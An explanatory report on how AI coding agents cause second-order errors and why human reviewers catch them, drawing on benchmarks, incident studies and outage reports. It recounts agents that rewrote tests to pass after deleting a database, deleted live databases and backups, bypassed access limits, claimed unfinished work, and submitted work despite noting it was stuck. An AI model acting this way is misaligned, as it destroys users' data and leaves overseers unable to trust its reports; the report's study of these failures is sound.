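# Human judgement in reviewing the work of AI coding assistants

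## What second-order errors are and how an assistant's change enters a codebase

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or changes code on request. Developers call it an agent when it also runs commands and tests by itself over many steps. Its harness is the software, instructions and checks around the model that let it work this way. Simpler assistants suggest the next few lines in the file a programmer has open. An agent takes a request in plain English, searches the project for relevant code and returns a complete change. People then decide whether to add that change to the codebase, which is all the source code for a team's product.

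Agents in late 2026 are strong programmers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes systems that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used a new model to complete migrations of software from one technology to another that were otherwise infeasible. Success is uneven but rising. Of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found rapid gains in public models too, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

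A skilled coder can still write a change that does not suit the project. The change can do what the developer asked and pass every test, yet cause damage in a part of the system that nobody opened while making it. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts and deal with the consequences, are usually best placed to notice.

### The path of a change

In an invented example, a shop sells monthly subscriptions through its website, and one of its developers asks an agent to add a button that lets customers delete their accounts.

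Such a request can be a typed prompt or an issue, which is a written record of a bug or a wanted feature that a team keeps alongside its code. On GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, a developer can assign an issue to the Copilot agent much as they would to a colleague. The agent then receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any extra instructions. According to GitHub's documentation, it does not receive comments added after the assignment, so a colleague who thinks of another requirement an hour later has to repeat it on the finished work.

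The agent next searches for files that look relevant and reads those, rarely the whole codebase. Their text goes into the context window, the limited amount of material a model can work from at one time. When the window fills up, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses the conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that the summary may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. The harness can also limit what the agent reads. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot's agent can by default access only the repository it is working in, which holds one project's files and their history. A company that keeps its website and mobile app in separate repositories can widen that access, but the agent still changes only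 one of them in a single run.

In the shop's repository, the agent finds the account page, the code behind it and the database table that has one row for each customer.

The agent then alternates between editing and testing. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. In Anthropic's example of fixing failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result informs the next step, and a long task can involve dozens of steps. How often a person steps in depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, a program called a classifier screens most actions in the background and blocks those it labels risky. Recent versions start in automatic mode in the terminal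 and the VS Code editor, so a developer who does not change the setting does not approve each step.

For the shop, the agent adds the button, which calls a new function that removes the customer's row from the database. It also writes three tests, all of which pass. They check that a logged-in customer sees the button, that pressing it removes the row, and that the former customer can no longer log in.

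Up to this point the agent has worked on a branch, a separate line of the project's history where changes don't affect anyone else's copy. The agent or the developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone must accept before it joins the shared codebase. The pull request shows the diff, the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new. Copilot's agent used to have to open a pull request for every task. Since March 2026 it can leave its work on the branch, so the developer can read the diff and ask for corrections before opening a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

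The reviewer, often the person who made the request, then reads the diff and either accepts it or leaves comments. In Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, comments start another round, in which the agent revises its work. On GitHub, automated workflows can run tests or publish software, and they may have access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot's agent pushes a change, a person therefore has to look at it and approve the run before these workflows start, unless the team has switched off this requirement. The shop's reviewer sees a button, a short function and three passing tests.

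If the reviewer accepts the change, someone merges the pull request and the change becomes part of the shared code. Other developers receive it with their next update and base new work on it. Many teams release first to staging, a test copy of the live system, and then to customers. A team can remove a merged change later, but removing it does not undo what the code has already done to data, customers or other programs.

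### First-order and second-order errors

A first-order error is a mistake visible in the changed code itself, such as a crash or a wrong result on the requested task. If the shop's button did nothing when pressed, that would be a first-order error, and the test that looks for the missing row would expose it. A second-order error appears only in the change's effects on other parts of the system, other people, or later work. Some are regressions, where something that worked before the change fails after it. Others are side effects, which are changes in behaviour that nobody requested.

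A first-order error that causes a crash or a failed test produces an error message during the session, which the agent can read before trying again. A second-order error often produces no message then, because the affected program may not be running, the affected colleague is working elsewhere, or the later work does not exist yet. Better models and more test runs should therefore remove first-order errors faster than second-order ones, unless somebody finds a way to make the distant consequences visible during the session.

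A case from the software-testing company Tricentis shows that the evidence of an error can appear far from the error itself. In Computer Weekly's *As agentic code accelerates software delivery, developers risk becoming the bottleneck*, Colwell describes an agent that was building a feature on a developer's machine when it found that a database connection was missing. Instead of reporting the problem, it rewrote the back end, the part of the program that runs on the server, to work without a database. It then deleted the database from staging, altered the release process so that the deletion would spread to later environments, and changed the tests so that they passed with no database present. The developer checked the result only superficially and saw passing tests. A health check on the staging system eventually caught the fault. Tricentis sells testing tools and so has an interest in such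 stories, and a single case does not show how common they are. It does show why a passing test is weak evidence when the agent has edited both the test and the code.

Developers who catch errors of this kind draw on three abilities that overlap in practice. Taste is the ability to tell which of several working solutions will be easiest to understand and change later. If two versions of a function return the same results but one repeats a calculation that the project already performs elsewhere, a developer with taste rejects the repetition before it causes problems. Critical judgement is the habit of testing a request's premises and a report's claims before accepting them. At Tricentis, it would have meant asking why a new feature required changes to the tests and the release process. Systems thinking means tracing how a change in one part affects the other parts and the people who use them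 over time. A developer who applied it to the deleted database would have asked which other environments and programs relied on it.

### How far a mistake reaches

Some second-order errors stay hidden much longer than others. Birgitta Böckeler's *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (March 2025), part of a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, offers a way to sort them. It draws on her several months of using agents, almost always to change existing codebases. The sessions impressed her, and some helped her build features in record time, but she corrected and steered the agent throughout and often discarded the result. She grouped the missteps she had to correct by what she calls their impact radius, which is how far the damage would have spread had she let them through.

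Mistakes with the narrowest reach affect the time to commit, which is how long a developer takes to get a piece of work finished and recorded in the project's history. They slow the developer down but seldom have wider effects. Sometimes the code did not work, and sometimes the agent misdiagnosed a problem. In one session, a build failed in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The agent blamed the build's processor setting and changed it, but the actual cause was that someone had copied in a folder of ready-made components meant for a different type of processor. Böckeler had seen this fault many times and quickly redirected the agent. She considers this group of mistakes the least troublesome because the failures are so obvious.

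Some of an agent's mistakes reach further and disrupt the team's flow during the current iteration, a stretch of work that typically lasts a week or two. An agent that was moving a website to new technology tried to convert every component of the interface at once. Böckeler would have started by connecting a single component through to the server, which would have shown early whether the new technology was suitable. In another case, an agent set up a project so that colleagues needed two commands to start the application when one would have been enough. She calls such consequences "second order effects" and says she can spot them because she ran into them repeatedly on earlier teams.

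Böckeler's clearest example in this group is another Docker build, which stopped with a memory error. The agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build used so much memory. Raising the limit can be the right repair if the program has a good reason to need the space. Otherwise, the build succeeds but whatever was consuming the memory remains, and the developer has lost the error message, the one clue that pointed to it. Böckeler notes that this kind of brute-force repair passes the problem to a later stage and to people who lack the context. The problem returns when the build outgrows the new limit or someone runs it on a smaller machine. By then it may land on a colleague who never saw the original error and has no reason to connect the failure with an old change to a setting.

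The errors with the widest reach affect long-term maintainability. The code keeps working but becomes harder to change. Böckeler found agents writing new tests where adding a line to an existing test would have been enough, so that one later edit could make several tests fail together. One agent built an interface component that already existed elsewhere in the application. Another built an elaborate component for displaying data when she needed a simple one. While reorganising code, an agent passed a value into a part of the program that could already get it from a connected service, which left future developers another link to understand and maintain. By her account, these faults may surface only weeks or months later, and her more than twenty years of experience mattered most here.

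The wider a mistake's reach, the later it is discovered, because people usually notice a mistake when it gets in their way. If code does not run, the developer who is watching notices within minutes. An awkward build procedure goes unnoticed until a colleague fetches the change and tries to start the application. A duplicated component goes unnoticed until someone alters one copy and finds the other unchanged. The person who encounters a wider-reaching mistake also knows less about how it arose, so it takes longer to trace.

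Böckeler used the agent modes of Cursor, Windsurf and Cline in early 2025, and today's agents are much more capable. Her evidence is one expert's experience, with examples but no counts, so it cannot show how often each misstep occurred even then. She noted that extra instructions made some missteps rarer but did not fully prevent them. Mistakes with the narrowest reach have probably declined the most since, because agents can detect many of them by running the code. The link between reach and delay depends much less on the tools than on how teams divide their work and when they return to old code.

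An error's order does not exactly match how far its effects reach. Böckeler places misunderstood requirements in the middle group, among the mistakes that disrupt a team, although code that does the wrong thing on the requested task contains a first-order error. The mistake can reach the team because the code runs, and its tests also pass if they rest on the same misunderstanding. This often happened to Böckeler when she had not described in detail what she wanted. She writes that catching it takes no special development experience, "just attention". That attention is most useful at the start of the work, while the agent is still interpreting the request.

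## How assistants fill gaps in a request with unstated assumptions

An agent has to interpret a request because people leave details out. In the shop's request for an account-deletion button, "delete" can mean at least three things. The program can hide the account by marking the customer's row as inactive, which keeps all the data. It can anonymise the account by replacing the name and email address with placeholders and keeping everything else. Or it can erase the row. In all three cases, the customer sees the same button and cannot log in afterwards.

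The shop's agent erased the row, though nobody had told it to. It chose a likely meaning of "delete" and wrote a function to match. A language model builds its output piece by piece, and each piece is a plausible continuation of the material in its context window. Current models can reason at length before they write code and may compare several readings of a request, but nothing requires them to list those readings or to stop when two are equally plausible. Later steps then build on the chosen reading. One of the agent's three tests checked that the row was gone, so a correct function for hiding accounts would have failed it. The agent finished by reporting that customers could now delete their accounts, which was true but left out that it had chosen erasure over two other options. The erasure was an unstated assumption, meaning a choice the assistant made, and did not report, about something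 the request did not specify.

These gaps are common in real work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. For example, if the shop's code already hides discontinued products instead of erasing them, an agent that reads it has a clue to what "delete" means there.

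In notes from January 2026, quoted in addyo's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained that models make "wrong assumptions on your behalf and run with them without checking". Within weeks, Karpathy had gone from writing about 80% of code by hand and with autocomplete to leaving about 80% to agents. The notes also say that models don't manage their confusion, seek clarification, point out inconsistencies, present trade-offs or push back when they should, and that they are still a little too ready to agree with the user. addyo describes how an entire feature can be built on one early misunderstanding that the developer discovers only several pull requests later. These are practitioners' impressions, without counts, and the models have changed since, but several experiments have measured the same behaviour.

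### How often models notice a gap and ask

In an early experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real GitHub issues that people had already checked for completeness. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that left out much of the detail. Agents then worked with the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had read the full issue and answered questions from it. A repair counted as successful if it passed the tests.

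When the models had to ask questions, every one solved significantly more issues than it did from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 54%. In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agents full issues or summaries at random and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. The models often did not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 8% of the full issues. When the researchers told the agents that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder, a model from Alibaba, never asked under any prompt. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 95% of the issues that were already complete.

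Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the summaries left out more code and error messages than people usually do. But somewhat newer models also asked inconsistently. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions and had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. By then, an agent may have built a good deal on a guess.

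Some gaps appear only after the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests for these with 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task. Some gaps were missing values that the task needed, such as what a program should return when it cannot read its input. Others were phrases with several meanings, or pairs of requirements that could not both hold. The agents had a tool that supplied a missing fact only when they asked specifically about it.

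On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% within three attempts when it had all the information, and 9.4% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. These falls are partly due to the study's design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing information, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. The share of gaps that the models resolved by asking questions is a fairer measure of their judgement. On the software tasks, it ranged from 23.5% to 36.2% across the four models.

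Asking questions only at the start would have caught few of these gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task and the tool for asking questions. It also didn't always act on the gaps it found. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. The GPT models more often worked from a wrong assumption without detecting any gap.

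Newer models do much better when their instructions require them to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions before writing the software, and then had to finish alone. GPT-5.6 Luna passed every acceptance test on 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% when it asked them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The 6% probably exaggerates the harm of guessing, because the tests expected particular commands and file formats, which an agent that asked no questions also had to guess. The simulated client was also unusually reliable, since a second model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it.

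GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, completing 67% of the jobs after questioning the client. Depending on the model, agents still misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed to them. *HiL-Bench* and *SWE-Clar* used different tasks and models, so the contrast between their results does not isolate the effect of telling an agent to ask. Taken with *Ambig-SWE*, though, the contrast suggests that agents are better at using an answer than at recognising that they need one.

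### When the user is wrong

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying would charge those customers twice. The owner has not seen the logs and might simply confirm the request if asked, so the agent has to check the logs itself.

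Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks on this pattern. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, records and behaviour, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. When an attempt fails, a simulated user complains about one visible consequence, such as the double charge, and the agent tries again. The first-attempt success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, and rose only to 29.7% after up to three further attempts. The opening instructions are thinner than many real ones, so these figures do not predict how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

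Instructing the agent to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as the complete specification, raised the share of requirements met at the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures occurred even though the information the agent needed was available. In an audit of 100 failed runs, 21 had printed the violated requirement during a trial run, but the agent never corrected the violation. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 10 it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

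Cursor, which makes a coding agent that can run models from several companies, includes similar tests in its in-house benchmark. Its staff built the benchmark after public scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. In one task, the user blames the wrong module, or part of the program, for a fault, to test whether the model challenges the user or pursues the mistaken diagnosis. Another task consists of a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to a crash, and the single word "fix". Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the whole benchmark, a record at the time. But this is a customer story published by the company that sells the model, and it gives no separate score for either task, so it is better evidence that Cursor's users write such requests than that Claude Fable 5 handles them well.

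### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about every detail would be slower than doing the work by hand. Whether a particular question is worthwhile depends on three quantities: the chance p that the agent's guess is wrong, the cost L of finding that out later, and the cost c of interrupting someone now. A guess costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so on average it costs p × L. A question costs c either way. Asking therefore pays when

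p × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent has a 30% chance of having misread "delete". If the mistake were discovered after the release, restoring customers' data and rewriting the function would take 20 hours, while a question would take 15 minutes of the developer's time. Guessing would then add six hours of work on average, 24 times as long as asking. The agent may also have a 40% chance of choosing wording for the button that the developer dislikes, but changing it takes five minutes, so guessing adds two minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask about the deletion and choose the label itself, even though it is more likely to be wrong about the label.

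Dividing both sides by L gives p > c/L, so c/L is the level of doubt above which the agent should ask. For the deletion, this is 15 minutes divided by 20 hours, or 1.25%, so the agent should ask unless it is nearly 99% sure of its reading.

An agent that misjudges p or L will ask at the wrong times even if it follows the rule perfectly. If it puts its chance of misreading "delete" at 1%, it expects a guess to waste 12 minutes and doesn't ask. It also doesn't ask if it judges p correctly but counts only the ten minutes needed to rewrite the function, because the expected loss is then three minutes. Overestimating p or L leads to needless questions. An agent that treats a poor label as a two-hour problem expects a guess to waste 48 minutes, so it asks. Twenty questions like that would take five hours of the developer's time.

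A model can leave gaps in a request unresolved and still ask unnecessary questions. Trinh and colleagues measure recall, the share of the gaps that an agent's questions resolve, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. On their software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved about 35% of the gaps, and nearly three-quarters of its questions didn't address one. They combine the two measures using their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

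There are ways to estimate p. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for finding questions whose answers would change a program's behaviour, and compares it with an older tool, ClarifyGPT. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from the same request and runs them all on the same inputs. If the results differ, the request has left open something that matters. For the shop, some versions might leave the customer's row in place and others remove it. The check can't detect a misreading that all the versions share, so it would miss the gap if every version removed the row.

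A simpler approach is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent to score how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and to ask a question if the score reaches a set threshold. But a fixed threshold treats the deletion and the button's label alike. By the rule above, the threshold should be lower when a mistake would do more harm. That harm is probably harder for an agent to judge than its own uncertainty, because a second-order error harms programs and people the agent has not seen.

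The rule also assumes that the answer resolves the uncertainty. With the timed-out payments, a question might take 15 minutes and leave p unchanged, so the agent would do better to read the logs. Investigating first also reduces the number of questions needed. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and learned nearly as much from about four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. An agent that guesses can lower L by stating the guess. If the pull request for the shop mentioned that the button erases the row instead of hiding the account, the reviewer could object before any customer pressed it. A written plan would let the developer object before the agent wrote any code.

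### What model developers want and what training may reward

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed misunderstanding a task among the risks, with the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what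 people want. Under the new version, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. In the shop example, that would mean checking the project and the developer's earlier remarks for the meaning of "delete", and considering that erasure is hard to reverse.

How much the update changes is open to dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. A request with two equally plausible readings is one such case.

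Anthropic wants its Claude models to be "genuinely helpful", according to *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Part of this is attending to "background desiderata", which an online *Glossary* of the document defines as implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet even if the user never states them and might not think to mention them. For example, if a shop's software already has a way of removing records, the user may expect new code to follow it. A model that infers such standards well needs to ask fewer questions. But relying on inference also gives a model a reason to act without asking, so it will make more unstated assumptions if it infers badly.

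Both documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters. The company says it is exploring new training methods, according to the same report.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that training rewards guessing. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so a model that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. They argue that current training has the same flaw, because it rewards finished tasks and answers that people prefer without penalising a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. If a training task leaves something open and nobody is there to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that guesses gets full marks whenever it is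 right. Over many such tasks, training would strengthen the habit of guessing. This is conjecture for commercial models, because their developers do not publish enough detail about training to check it. Companies may also prefer agents that seldom interrupt, since many customers want to leave them running unattended, but this too is conjecture.

There is firmer evidence that different rewards can change the habit. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks with planted gaps. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more of the gaps in tasks it had not seen, asked more relevant questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions on software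 repairs, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. The experiment does not show which rewards gave commercial models their present habits, or whether the gains would carry over to larger models working with real users, who are less patient than a simulated one.

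## How a correct-looking change breaks something elsewhere

Suppose the shop's developer did want "delete" to mean erasing the customer's row, so the agent guessed correctly. Its function works and its three tests pass. The change can still break other programs that use that row.

### How parts of a system depend on each other

The most visible link between two pieces of code is a call, where one function runs another and uses its result. If an agent renames the function that looks up a customer, every function that still calls it by the old name fails. These links are fairly easy to trace because searching for the name finds most of the callers.

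Two programs can also share data without calling each other. The shop's account page and its billing program both use the customer table, so a change in what one writes alters what the other reads. A search for the name of the new deletion function would not find the billing program, which never calls it, so the developer would have to search for the table instead.

Other code depends on timing. A race condition occurs when two processes act on the same thing and the result depends on which finishes first. In October 2025, a race condition disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Hall's *AI code quality* (2026), the fault was in automated software and erased the network address of a database service, and the disruption spread through AWS. Hall notes that AI-written code was not the cause.

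Programs also depend on configuration settings, such as addresses, memory limits and schedules, which teams usually store apart from the main code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) argues that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year. The defects were in code, but no newly merged pull request set them off.

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report on its November 2026 outage, which shows how several dependencies can combine. In July, Microsoft released a repair to the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365, its online office software. The repair contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain type of load, but that load did not occur for more than three months. Then, on one day, the Teams chat service switched to a gateway that it shared with the company's email service,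 nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service, and the American working day reached its peak. As servers locked up, the traffic software sent their users to the remaining servers and overloaded those too. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved, so people working without them also make second-order errors of this kind.

The hardest dependencies to find are those on behaviour that nobody promised. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a piece of software has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not its makers guaranteed them. *Hyrum's Law* (2022) retells an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*, in which programs store items in a kind of set that guarantees no particular order. If the items always come out in the same order anyway,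 users may write code that relies on it. A later change to the set that alters the order can then break their code, even though the order was never guaranteed.

The shop could have such a dependency. Nobody has ever deleted a row from its customer table, so the customer numbers run without gaps. Someone in marketing may have built a monthly report that uses the highest customer number as the customer count. The first deletion would make that report wrong.

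### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis is a way to find these dependencies before a release. The developer lists everything that reads or writes the thing about to change and works out what each item will do differently. The developer then repeats this for whatever uses those items' output, and so on outward.

A reviewer tracing what a change might affect can stop following one path at a contract that a test checks. A contract is a stated promise about what one part of a system provides to another, for example that every invoice has a number, a date and an amount. If the test shows that the promise still holds after the change, code that relies on it should work as before. But according to Hyrum's law, when an interface has enough users, some will also depend on behaviour the contract doesn't promise, and a change to that behaviour can break their code even if the test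 passes.

In the shop, a search for the customer table might turn up four programs besides the account page.

| Program | What it does with the customer's row | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | Checks the password | Refuses the login, as intended |
| Support tool | Displays past orders to staff | Staff cannot find a former customer who wants a refund |
| Newsletter program | Copies email addresses every Sunday | Keeps writing to the customer until the next copy |
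| Nightly billing job | Looks up the name and payment details for each invoice | Skips the customer |

The billing job does the most harm. On the first of each month, it invoices customers for the previous month. For each subscription, it looks up the customer's row and creates an invoice, but it skips the subscription if there is no row. A programmer added that rule years ago so that a few leftover test accounts would not stop the whole run. A customer who used the service throughout March and deleted the account on 31 March has no row when the job runs on 1 April, so they never receive an invoice for March.

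The job reports no error. If the shop has 10,000 customers and 50 of them leave this way in a month, the total falls by half a percent, which is easy to overlook.

A reviewer can follow the links outward from the billing job to find what else the change affects. The accounts add up the invoices, so their totals are now too low, and the tax return relies on the accounts. Another link leads to the company that processes card payments. Its contract with the shop requires an amount and a card reference for each charge, and a test checks that the shop sends both. A list with one charge missing still meets that contract, so the reviewer can stop following that link there.

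None of the agent's three tests can reveal the missing invoice, because they never run the billing job and they use a made-up customer who owes nothing. One passes because the row is gone, and the missing row causes the fault. Older tests of the billing job pass too, because each starts by creating a customer whose row is in place.

A test could catch the fault by creating a customer with a month of unpaid use, deleting the account, running the billing job and checking for an invoice. The test is short, but somebody has to suspect a connection between account deletion and billing before writing it. A database can also refuse to remove a row while other rows refer to it, which would produce an error message instead of a silent loss. That works only if somebody has declared the link between the two tables.

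Impact analysis takes time, and teams under pressure cut it short. In November 2026, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched security patches. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

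### Three kinds of side effect

In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude Code's standing instructions to tell a new model that tended to be wordy to write at most 25 words between actions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the release, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

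An agent can also make an edit that the task did not require. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to add new code to a live service without modifying any existing code. The agent modified a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a component, as the developer's instructions allowed, but did not check that it worked on the service's platform, and this crashed the live system.

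The third kind of side effect comes from a command that an agent runs on a live system. According to Woodruff, in April 2026 an agent deleted a startup's live database and every backup of its storage volumes with a single command that took nine seconds.

People often disagree about who or what is responsible for such events. The Financial Times linked a disruption at AWS in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role, which determines what a user or program may do. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the disruption affected one service in one region. Amazon calls the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false", according to GeekWire. It nonetheless began requiring peer review for access to production (live) systems.

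These side effects need different checks. A reviewer can find an unrequested edit by reading the whole diff. When the task required the edit, the diff shows the edit but not the unchanged code it breaks, so the reviewer has to look beyond the diff. A command run on a live database may not appear in the diff, and the damage is done before any review begins. Only limiting the agent's access or requiring a person's approval beforehand can prevent it.

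### What users have reported

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools. They used votes from three language models to select 789 issues that appeared to describe harm from ordinary use, and human annotators confirmed 547 of them. The researchers sorted these incidents into 33 categories, and an incident could belong to several. The table gives the five most common.

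| Category | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Got around a limit on its access | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the project's state or of earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
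| Deception | Claimed to have done something without evidence that it had | 86 | 15.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. Of all the incidents, 411 degraded a system, 170 involved lost data and 48 cost somebody money. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, tasks that require permission to change things.

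These figures count complaints, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. People are more likely to report dramatic failures. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, because it is popular and has an active issue page, and most date from 2025. At least one problem, contextual forgetting, may already have become rarer. Reports of it peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell every month to five in January 2026, possibly because newer models can work with more text at once.

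The sample probably also understates how often necessary edits have overlooked consequences. To report one, a user has to notice the damage and trace it back to the agent, which is harder when an invoice never appears than when files vanish. In one reported case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development database. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. The set-up should have cost about $30.

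### Regressions over repeated changes

A controlled experiment can measure rates, which can't be worked out from complaints. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to make it pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead.

The work proceeds in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an architect agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a programmer agent changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then reruns the tests, and the next round builds on the resulting code. An early shortcut can therefore make later rounds harder, which a test of a single repair would not show.

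Chen and colleagues score each version of the code by the number of relevant tests it passes. Let n₀ be that number at the start, n the number now and n* the number in the target version. As long as n is at least n₀, the score is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀)

If the number of passing tests, n, falls below its starting value, n₀, the score is (n − n₀) / n₀, which is negative. A project that starts with 100 passing tests and should reach 150 scores 0.6 when 130 pass and −0.1 when 90 pass. The benchmark's measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of these scores over all rounds, in which later rounds can count for more.

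Because the score depends only on the total, it can hide regressions. A round that repairs ten tests and breaks four scores the same as one that repairs six and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often a model completed a whole task without ever breaking a test that had passed. Most models did this in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did it in more than half.

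That is a strict standard, since one regression in any round counts as failure. A modest risk per change adds up when an agent makes many changes in a row. If every task took all 20 rounds and each round carried the same independent risk, a 6.7% chance of a regression per round would leave 25% of tasks without one.

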